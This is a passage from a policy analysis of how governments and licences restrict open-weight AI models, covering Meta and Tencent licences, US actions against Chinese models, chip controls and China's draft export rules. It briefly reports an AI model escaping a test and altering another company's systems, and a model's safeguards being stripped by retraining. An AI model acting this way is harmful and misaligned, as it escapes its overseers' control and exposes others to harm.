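Cerqueira Da Costa also reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and treats the difference as evidence of violations. But the Act requires a summary of the data, and the developers of many older models still have time to provide one. The figures therefore don't establish how many developers have broken the law, though they show how much compliance work may remain.

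### Licences that leave out Europe

Meta and Tencent have both published some models under licences that exclude Europeans.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training on Facebook and Instagram posts, so privacy law was probably a bigger factor than the AI Act. That September it published Llama 3.2 under terms that denied people living in the EU and companies based there the rights to the multimodal versions. The text-only versions had no such restriction. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was entirely multimodal and had the same exclusion.

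Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, did not apply in the EU. Licences for later Hunyuan models, including its video generator, also excluded the United Kingdom and South Korea. The United Kingdom had no general AI law, so AI legislation alone can't explain the exclusions.

The two companies drew the line differently. Meta's terms depend on who the user is, and Tencent's on where the use takes place:

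| Situation | Meta's multimodal Llama models | Tencent's later Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs the model on a server in Frankfurt | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A French company runs the model in Texas | Forbidden | Allowed, if it doesn't use the results in an excluded place |
| A person in Lyon uses an American product built on the model | Allowed | Forbidden |

Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 put European developers at a disadvantage but let European consumers use products built on the model. An American travel company can offer guests in Lyon a photo search built on Llama 3.2, but a French competitor cannot build the same tool.

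The files stayed easy to get. Meta asks people for their name and country before giving them access on Hugging Face, but others have posted copies elsewhere. Cerqueira Da Costa notes that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered the excluded Llama models to anyone. Tencent's weights were on Hugging Face with no regional block. A student in Lyon who downloads them has no licence to use them, but Tencent has little reason to find and sue the student.

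A company faces more risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's guide for businesses, treats the licence as the first legal issue to settle before using an open model. A European software company that ignored the exclusion could face a claim from the developer, and its customers might demand a promise that it had the right to use everything in its product. A bank's lawyers would probably reject the model even if nobody had ever sued over such a model. Companies can also break the terms by accident if they use an undocumented derivative of Hunyuan.

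European law can add to the risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU has not placed its model on the European market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the model developer's duties and might have to summarise training data it has never seen. Tencent's licence is closer to a clear exclusion than Meta's, because Meta allows products containing its models to reach European users.

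These licences are a small test of the Brussels effect. Both companies treated Europe differently in their licences without making a separate file for it, so Bradford's condition of non-divisibility did not hold. European rules neither stopped the releases nor led other countries to receive a version designed for Europe. The rules probably reduced open business use in Europe, but download counts cannot show by how much. Companies there could also switch to Qwen or Mistral, whose licences did not exclude them. They would lose much more if every leading developer adopted terms like Tencent's.

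## What a national law can still restrict

A licence that excludes Europeans deters only people who worry about being sued. A government can do more, because it can fine a company, stop buying from it or cut off its supply of chips. In 2026 American officials considered using most of these powers against Chinese open-weight models. By early December they had barred DeepSeek from federal agencies' computers and tightened the rules on chips, but private companies could still run Chinese models.

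### Washington after Kimi K3

The debate grew more urgent in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Trump administration looked for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. Officials discussed cybersecurity warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchasing. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Anyone supplying controlled American goods to a foreign organisation on that list needs a licence. Lawfare also mentions the idea of an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

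On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese companies to the Entity List. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations then signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. By mid-November, the government had not punished any Chinese developer over the new models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

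By then, the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a milder plan, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

### What three companies told Congress

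In April, two House committees investigating the use of Chinese AI models wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They asked why the companies had chosen the models and what contact they had with the developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The committees added DoorDash to the investigation in July. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged that American companies might choose these models for their lower cost, good performance and greater customisation.

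The committees published their report on 20 November. Besides the assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, Airbnb uses a retrained Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". That can be true despite its use of Qwen, because a company may give simple, frequent tasks to a cheap Chinese model and most of its other work to American ones.

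DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. IANS reported that the company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 in computing and other running expenses. The total was therefore at least $125,000, which is small for a company of DoorDash's size, though it could be much higher. DoorDash's six-month estimate for replacing a model applied to only one, which was embedded in a larger system. The company said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

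Press reports had already covered Anysphere's case, Composer 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees called the three companies illustrative, so their experience does not show how common such use is. The report also put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads from the leading model library at 41%, although such shares depend heavily on which models one counts.

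The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee considers AI models harder to remove than radios on a tower, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. This does make models harder to find, but DoorDash's evidence suggests that once a company has found one, replacing it is often much easier than replacing a radio. Replacement would cost more if the only good substitutes were expensive.

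Several of the report's 12 recommendations aim to make American models more competitive or to trace where models come from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a national programme for American open-weight models, a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The proposed bans on Chinese models would apply only to federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, so they would not affect Airbnb's customer service.

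The chairmen worry about both dependence on Chinese suppliers and attacks using Chinese models. Their proposed bans address the dependence. As a warning about attacks, the report cites breaches at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Forbidding American contractors to use DeepSeek would not have hindered that attacker.

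### A ban or a safety test

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. Its drafters would have to decide which models it covered, which would be hard if the ban were based on origin. For example, an American company did about three-quarters of the computing for Composer 2 but started from a Chinese model. A ban on every model with a Chinese ancestor would cover a great many American products, but if retraining exempted a model, companies could escape the ban by retraining a little.

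The drafters would also have to decide whether to ban downloads, hosting, commercial use or all three, and give companies time to replace models they already use. DoorDash, for instance, might need up to six months to replace its embedded model.

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also ask how a ban would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The effect may depend on the country. An American ban would move customers towards American suppliers. If a small country banned foreign open models, its companies might have to rely on closed services that a foreign government could switch off, as the US government did with Fable and Mythos. A downloaded copy of Kimi carries less of that risk.

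In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) would require every model to pass the same safety tests, wherever it came from. In another article he gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less strictly just because the public can download it. He also thinks that requiring every developer to pass before entering the American market would give Washington more leverage in safety talks with China.

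The usual objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards after it has passed. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by retraining or distillation. This understates the difference, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts, while nobody supervises a downloaded copy. The House report describes a model from Zhipu, now Z.ai, that refused about 95% of harmful requests as published, but between 3% and 6% after modification costing an estimated $4,400.

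A useful test would therefore have to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed. The best open models might then fail while closed models with similar abilities passed, because the developers of closed models keep control of them. The rule would still apply equally to models from any country, but it would treat open and closed models differently. It would also do little to reduce dependence on Chinese models, since one could pass every safety test and still take over the market.

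CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise wants tests before restrictions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, 2026) warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Brookings opposes a ban on Chinese models altogether, arguing that it would weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

Any test needs a penalty for failure, so the government would need the same means of enforcement as for a ban:

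| Measure | Whom it binds | Kind of spread it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to hosting platforms | Sites that store weights | Access |
| Liability for cloud companies | Companies that run models or rent out computers | Business use, and access to large models |
| Government purchasing rules | Agencies and their contractors | Business use |
| Disclosure | Companies that use the models | Business use |
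| Sanctions lists | Developers and anyone who trades with them | Business use and renewal |
| Penalties for possession | Anyone with a copy | Access and business use |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers, data centres and developers | Renewal |

None of these measures would end the existence of weights that are already public.

### Hosting platforms and the case of Civitai

A proposal published in Tech Policy Press in July would require cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model had passed American safety tests before hosting it. Platforms could comply fairly easily for famous models. A tiny fraction of Hugging Face's repositories accounts for almost all downloads, so removing a few dozen popular ones would inconvenience many casual users.

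Altered copies would be much harder to remove. Platforms often recognise forbidden images by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each file with a list of known fingerprints. Compressing or lightly retraining a model changes its fingerprint, even if the model behaves much as before. Software that compares models' weights, like Bin Adil and Aamir's, could find many of these copies, but the platform would have to run it on millions of repositories. Users could also turn to ModelScope, which is in China. The United States would have to block foreign websites to stop them.

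Civitai, an American site where people share models that generate images, shows what pressure on a host can do. Many of its models were small add-ons that let a larger model generate images of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 such models available for download, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the models imitated women.

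In spring 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from the companies that processed its card payments. Its card processor left anyway in May. Later that month Civitai banned models of real people and said the ban was a condition for talks with new payment partners. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had posted more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. If this figure and the earlier count cover the same kind of model, roughly one in seven had reappeared there within two months. Others may have moved elsewhere. But people could no longer find such a model by searching the best-known site for a celebrity's name, so downloads may have fallen by more than the number of models did, though nobody seems to have measured this.

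Civitai responded differently to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites with pornography to check visitors' ages. It decided that it could not afford to comply, so it blocked British visitors in late July 2025 and left the site unchanged for everyone else. A British user with a VPN could still reach it.

The payment companies changed what Civitai offered worldwide because it needed their services for customers everywhere, whereas it could give up the British market. A government that wants to influence a foreign host may therefore get further by putting pressure on the host's bank or card processor than by ordering the host to change. This would work less well on Hugging Face's Chinese competitors, which don't depend on American payment companies, or on volunteers who share files for free.

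### How much hardware a large model needs

Khawam's case for export controls after publication depends on finding the right chokepoints. For the largest models, the most promising chokepoint is probably the hardware that runs them.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes,

or about 1.4 terabytes. To answer quickly, a computer has to keep them in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The number required depends on how much memory each one has:

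| Accelerator | Memory | Number needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 18 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 5 |

Companies usually install eight accelerators in a server. A server with eight H200s has too little memory for K3. Eight B200s can hold the weights but leave only about 40 gigabytes for everything else, including the data the model stores while processing each conversation. A server with eight B300s has plenty of memory, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars and uses about as much power as five or six electric kettles running continuously.

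Running K3 slowly costs less. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000, and three of them would have just enough memory for the four-bit version. Compressing each weight to two bits would halve the file to 700 gigabytes, but the answers would get worse. A small group could run K3 this way at home, but it would be too slow for a company that needed to serve thousands of customers.

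For most people, renting hardware makes more sense than buying it. If each accelerator cost $5 an hour, a server with eight would cost $40 an hour, or about $200 for an afternoon. Holding American cloud companies liable for hosting Chinese models would therefore affect many more users than the number who own suitable hardware. Fireworks AI and Microsoft know which models they offer under their own names and could withdraw them within a day.

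A cloud company knows much less when it rents out an empty server and the customer loads the software. If it were liable for whatever its customers ran, it would have to inspect their files or demand assurances, and many would object. If it were liable only when it knew about a forbidden model, it would have a reason not to look. A customer could also rent from a foreign company. The extra distance would hardly matter to a programmer, but a bank might be unable to send its customers' records abroad.

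Controls on cloud companies have very little effect on small models, because people can run them on their own computers. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Mistral-7B runs on an ordinary laptop. A personal computer running such a model looks much like any other. Controlling access to hardware therefore helps only while the abilities a government fears require a large model.

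Export law applies only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, so it can cover a shipment of chips to Malaysia but not Airbnb's use of Qwen on American servers. To restrict that use, Congress or the president would need a rule based on other powers, such as those the Commerce Department used against Kaspersky.

### Government purchasing and disclosure

A government can refuse to buy products without forbidding anyone else to use them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that federal agencies are largely free to favor American models while private companies run whatever weights they like. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

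The order named only DeepSeek, though other developers had similar models. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that a government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. If agencies replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, the order would have done little to reduce dependence on China.

The House chairmen's proposal would go further because it covers contractors. Federal contractors include many of the country's largest companies, and some would probably find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep them away from government projects. This is a smaller-scale example of Bradford's non-divisibility. But a contractor could also break the rule unknowingly. If its programmers used Composer 2 to write code for the Navy, the company would have used a Chinese-derived model on a federal contract, even though it had bought an American product.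 The proposal allows waivers in a few cases, but a company would have to know it was using the model to request one.

Disclosure would depend on the same knowledge. Airbnb could easily add a sentence about Qwen to its website, but a small hotel chain that bought its booking assistant from a software company might have no idea which model was inside. A bill of materials would help if every supplier provided an accurate one, but if a single supplier left out a model, the companies that bought from it might not know they were using that model.

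The administration would also have to decide how much use counts. A $5,000 threshold like DoorDash's would exclude brief experiments, but it could also exclude important work done with a cheap model, especially since low cost is the main attraction of Chinese models.

It's hard to predict whether disclosure would reduce use. Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee, called it an important step. Business customers might ask awkward questions, and a supplier that sells to hospitals or the army might switch models. People booking a holiday probably wouldn't read the notice, and the notices would embarrass companies less as more of them posted one. Disclosure would at least produce a list of which companies openly use which models, which doesn't exist now.

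### Sanctions lists

The Entity List mainly restricts what people can send to a listed company, rather than what they can download from it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* therefore overstates the list's reach when it says that listing a laboratory would effectively block Americans from its technology unless they had a licence.

Z.ai is already a test case, because the Commerce Department put it on the list in January 2025. The company kept publishing its GLM models, and Americans kept downloading them. The House report cites a federal assessment that Z.ai's newest model was better at hacking than any other open-weight model released to that point. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips and may have slowed the company down, but it didn't stop Z.ai's models from improving or reaching Americans.

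Treasury sanctions are harsher, since they forbid Americans almost any dealings with a sanctioned company. They would probably end arrangements like Moonshot's commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, but would matter less to Airbnb and DoorDash, which pay no Chinese developer. Lawyers would have to work out whether accepting the licence that comes with a free download counts as a forbidden dealing, and cautious companies might stop using the models before that was settled.

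Sanctions could become more effective if Chinese developers charge for their models more often. The House report notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Treasury can find and forbid these contracts and the payments made under them. A developer could avoid this by giving the model away again, but would lose the income.

### Penalties for possession

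The government could also punish people for having forbidden weights. The closest American proposal, discussed in a Just Security article against blanket bans, was a 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley to ban imports of Chinese AI and exports of American AI to China. The ban would have covered open models. Wilful violations could have led to 20 years in prison, as they can under export law. Congress did not pass the bill.

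Such a law would apply to everyone, but the risk of getting caught would vary greatly. Suppose 100,000 people in Arland keep a copy of Heron at home and prosecutors bring 50 cases a year. Each person's risk of prosecution would be one in 2,000 a year, and many would ignore it. An Arland company with 500 employees would run a higher risk, because any engineer who left on bad terms could report it. The harshest measure would thus still work mostly on companies, which milder measures could reach without threatening students with prison.

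MacCarthy compares outlawing dangerous models with laws against child sexual abuse images. Those laws have broad public support, and the images have no legitimate use, whereas Airbnb runs customer service on Qwen and thousands of researchers study open-weight models. Security companies also need forbidden models to learn how attackers will use them. A possession law would have to exempt these people, and each exemption would leave more legal copies that someone could leak. Courts might also reject the law on free speech grounds, so Vagle wants any licensing system to include protections from the start.

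### Chips and the next model

Restrictions on chips make it harder for a developer to train its next model. After limiting chip exports to China in 2022, the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make advanced chips, according to the American Action Forum, a research group.

Chinese developers got around the controls in several ways. Nvidia at first designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and DeepSeek trained V3 on these. Smugglers also shipped restricted chips through third countries under false paperwork. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, so the true number is highly uncertain. A House investigation published in November 2026 again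 alleged sophisticated smuggling networks, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

A simpler way was to leave the chips abroad. A Chinese company could rent accelerators in a data centre in Southeast Asia, send its training data there and download the finished weights. The chips never entered China, so the original controls did not cover the arrangement.

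The Commerce Department tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule applies to the chips, the United States doesn't have to regulate every foreign rental contract. A data centre that ignores it risks losing its supply of new chips.

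Developers will probably look for gaps in this rule too. A Chinese company could rent computing through a front company registered elsewhere, or rent small amounts from many data centres. It could also rely more on Chinese-made chips. The rule's effect will depend partly on whether American officials can identify the real customers, which they have struggled to do with smuggled chips.

The best available estimate of the possible effect comes from Moonshot. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 came out about six months apart. If Moonshot released a major model only once a year, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three, and a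 year old just before each release instead of six months. Each new version might also be a smaller improvement, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

This is a forecast of what a complete loss of access would do, and the rule is only weeks old. Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still built competitive models, because developers also improve by making their methods more efficient. As with the encryption controls, nobody can observe the models these companies would have trained with more chips.

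Chip controls have an advantage over an American release rule because they affect all Chinese developers, including those with no American customers. They can therefore delay the models most likely to replace any that American developers stop publishing. But a shortage of chips also gives a developer like Moonshot more reason to publish, so under tighter controls Chinese developers could produce fewer new models but publish a larger share of them. The controls would also do little to keep people from using models already released, since a finished model needs far less computing to run than to train.

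## What leads other governments to adopt similar limits

Chip controls may slow Chinese developers, but a limit on open weights would achieve far more if China adopted one too. In the earlier example, a ban in Arland alone left a 0.82 chance that someone would publish a particular model. If Borland copied the ban, the chance would fall to 0.10. Political scientists have long studied when governments copy each other's policies, though mostly ordinary ones such as taxes and smoking bans.

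### Four ways a policy can spread

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a policy changes the likelihood that others choose it. Researchers usually distinguish four mechanisms, which predict different things about limits on open weights:

| Mechanism | Why the second government acts | Prediction for limits on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger government threatens it or offers it a reward | Countries that depend on American chips or European customers adopt limits first |
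| Competition | It fears losing business or hopes to win some | Other governments stay permissive, to attract the developers and users that a restrictive country gives up |
| Learning | It sees what the policy achieved elsewhere | Limits spread after one clearly works, or after an open model does visible harm |
| Emulation | It wants to resemble countries it respects | Laws use the same words and thresholds, even in countries with few developers |

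Charles Shipan and Craig Volden tested all four on smoking restrictions in 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000, and found signs of each. For instance, competition can make a town hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can easily drive to the next town. Imitation of larger cities faded sooner than the other effects.

One country's ban on open-weight models can make it more expensive for others to follow. Suppose Borland's developers earn $200 million a year from customers they attract with open models, and a ban in Arland sends them another $50 million a year of business. Copying the ban would then cost Borland $250 million a year, up from $200 million before Arland acted.

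Governments are likely to learn slowly whether such limits work, because nobody can observe the attacks that an unpublished model would have made possible. Learning is also hard to distinguish from emulation, because a government that copies a law out of respect for the government that wrote it will usually say that it studied the results. The timing and wording of a law can help distinguish the two.

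### The AI Act's few imitators

The EU's AI Act is the most prominent AI law that other governments could copy, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that few were doing so. Some countries have since acted:

| Country | What it has done | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Began writing the Act into national law | Nearly complete |
| Peru | Passed two AI laws, with 17 more bills proposed by 2025 | Close on paper, with weak oversight |
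| Brazil | Passed a bill in the Senate in December 2024; the lower house had yet to vote in 2025 | Similar risk categories, which industry lobbying weakened |
| Vietnam | Passed a general AI law, in force since March 2026 | Some, since duties depend on risk |
| South Korea | Passed a general AI law, in force since January 2026 | Similar language, much lighter duties |
| Japan | Passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, without fines | Slight |
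| United Kingdom | Relied on existing regulators and guidance for each industry, as of 2025 | Slight |

Canada had worked on a similar bill since 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session.

Norway is not an EU member, but it must adopt many EU laws to take part in the EU's single market. This is the closest of these cases to coercion, although Norway accepted the arrangement long ago. South Korea borrowed from EU law more selectively. Under its law, the developer of a "high-impact" system files a risk review with a ministry, and outside certification is optional. CEPA puts the largest fine at 30 million won, about €21,000. The European maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover, or €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. South Korea also offers its AI companies tax breaks and research money. It apparently wanted to sort AI by risk,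 as the EU does, without burdening companies that compete with American and Chinese ones.

CEPA attributes the weak response partly to the Act's complexity. Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, describes a "patchwork effect" from combining product safety checks, assessments of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. The Act also requires companies to pay for audits and documentation before they sell anything. Many governments also expect AI to bring more benefits than risks.

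None of these laws forbids developers to publish weights. The EU AI Act has no such ban for other governments to copy, and its most distinctive rule for open models exempts the smaller ones from some paperwork. Even a faithful copy of the Act would do little to stop open models from appearing. South Korea imposes safety duties on the largest models based on the computing power used to train them, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The threshold in its implementing decree is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure and the same as California's.

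### Why China lets its developers publish

China matters more than any of these countries because its developers publish most of the capable open-weight models. Its government has several reasons to let them continue.

A shortage of computing power gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their models, because they can then benefit from improvements that outsiders make with their own staff and chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, since investors might pay for more chips, and tests of finished models show a much smaller gap, usually four to eight months. But the four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350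 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption of published models leads to improvements, which attract more users.

Openness also helps Chinese chipmakers. According to Liang, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If a popular model's weights are public, a chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to that model without waiting for the developer. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) lists the engineering time that laboratories spend adapting models to Chinese chips as one of the main burdens of the chip shortage.

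Chinese officials also hope for influence abroad, especially in poorer countries. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The plan is for other countries to emulate China, but a user can easily take a free model and ignore its maker's views on regulation.

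Publishing their models also helps developers reach foreign customers who distrust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning the connection through which customers send requests to a company's servers. Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024 but reversed that decision after DeepSeek released R1. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, says developers also expect open models to bring them customers for cloud computing and support.

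Chinese banks, ministries and the military can run an open model on computers with no outside connection and retrain it on secret data. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China but leave users dependent on a supplier. However, the government could ban exports of model weights and still keep these benefits by letting developers share weights only within the country.

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Chinese media reported a dispute at Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more income from paid access. American chip controls and American distrust of Chinese services both help keep Chinese models open. If Chinese developers had plenty of chips and foreigners trusted their services, more companies would probably favour paid access, and the government would lose less by restricting publication.

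### The talks of 2026

Chinese experts began discussing limits before the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. In May, at a meeting organised by a division of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would need a security assessment, and developers would in principle keep the most sensitive technology private. In a paper, the researcher Huang Li called for a list of models that nobody could publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

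The Ministry of Commerce then held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in early July. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed, and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. Two of Reuters' sources thought the limits might apply only to future models. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, officials raised the narrower option of stopping foreigners from downloading weights but still letting them use the models as a service.

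The government was already trying to keep AI companies and technology in the country. In April it had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. In June it tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

*Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, describes the talks as mirroring Washington's June order against Anthropic's models. The order may well have encouraged Chinese officials, but the idea cannot have started there, because Chinese lawyers were already discussing it in May. Some Chinese scholars had been recommending different controls for different levels of risk since 2024.

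The talks did not stop the next big release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, less than three weeks after the Reuters report. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it.

### What the October draft covers

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of technology exports that are banned or require a licence. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies, starting immediately and until a final list takes effect.

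The best public account of the thresholds is Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, which reprints a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. It gives three measures for large models:

- more than 10^26 FLOP of computing,
- more than 2 trillion parameters, or
- abilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

A model's training data can also bring it under the controls, whatever its size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on "core data", a Chinese legal category for the information most important to national security, and restrict those trained on "important data", a less sensitive category. A model trained on detailed maps or government records might fall under one of these rules, while a general chatbot trained on public web pages might avoid both.

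The computing threshold would probably catch few of the models that Chinese companies publish. Many of them use only a small part of their weights at a time, which keeps training cheap. With the common estimate of six operations per active weight per token, a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time would reach 10^26 FLOP only after training on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^10) ≈ 3.3 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 330 trillion, more than 20 times as many as DeepSeek V3. Further training after the initial stage would add to the total, but a developer could stay well below the threshold and still build a very capable model.

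The other two measures, size and ranking, cover more models. Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked in the top three on one index of abilities. A developer could avoid the size limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking is harder to evade but also harder to apply, because leaderboards disagree and a model's place can change within a week. Unlike a fixed number of operations, the ranking adjusts to progress, since a model that is tenth today stops qualifying once a stronger one appears.

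A model that meets one of these measures does not necessarily need an ordinary licence. The treatment depends on what the developer does with it, as a ministry spokesperson explained to the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
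| Sends someone weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or API | Outside the controls |
| Provides a small version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

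The ministry says a company with an automatic licence can in most cases export as soon as it reports. Moonshot could then release Kimi worldwide more easily than it could install a private copy for one bank in Jakarta. The American AI Diffusion rule had the same oddity, since it controlled closed weights but not published ones.

It is unclear how far the exception for publishing extends. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software flaws. No licence is available for prohibited technology. An official could argue that a general model good enough at writing malicious code is prohibited, so its developer could not publish it. But the ministry has said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies (ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026),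 and a developer could reply that its model is such a product. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies were waiting for clearer guidance.

### A closing door or a registration desk?

Some foreign analysts and investors took the draft as a sign that China was ending AI exports. Yuyuan Tantian disputed this and reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered. If so, both completed the new procedure within six days of the announcement.

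Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an English version in which the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like government approval. The Chinese text says that they completed the registration and then the open-sourcing and licensing, which is closer to submitting a form. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and the post does not name the models, so it is weak evidence about how officials would treat the strongest models.

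Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, so it is presumably also over the size limit, yet the company published the weights in early November, when the registration requirement was in force. If officials had wanted to block the most capable models immediately, this would have been an obvious one to stop.

The form suits a sale to one customer better than a public upload. Companies must give details of the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price, but a developer that puts weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient and charges nothing. The government still learns about the release beforehand, so officials have time to call the company. The American encryption controls gave officials similar advance notice.

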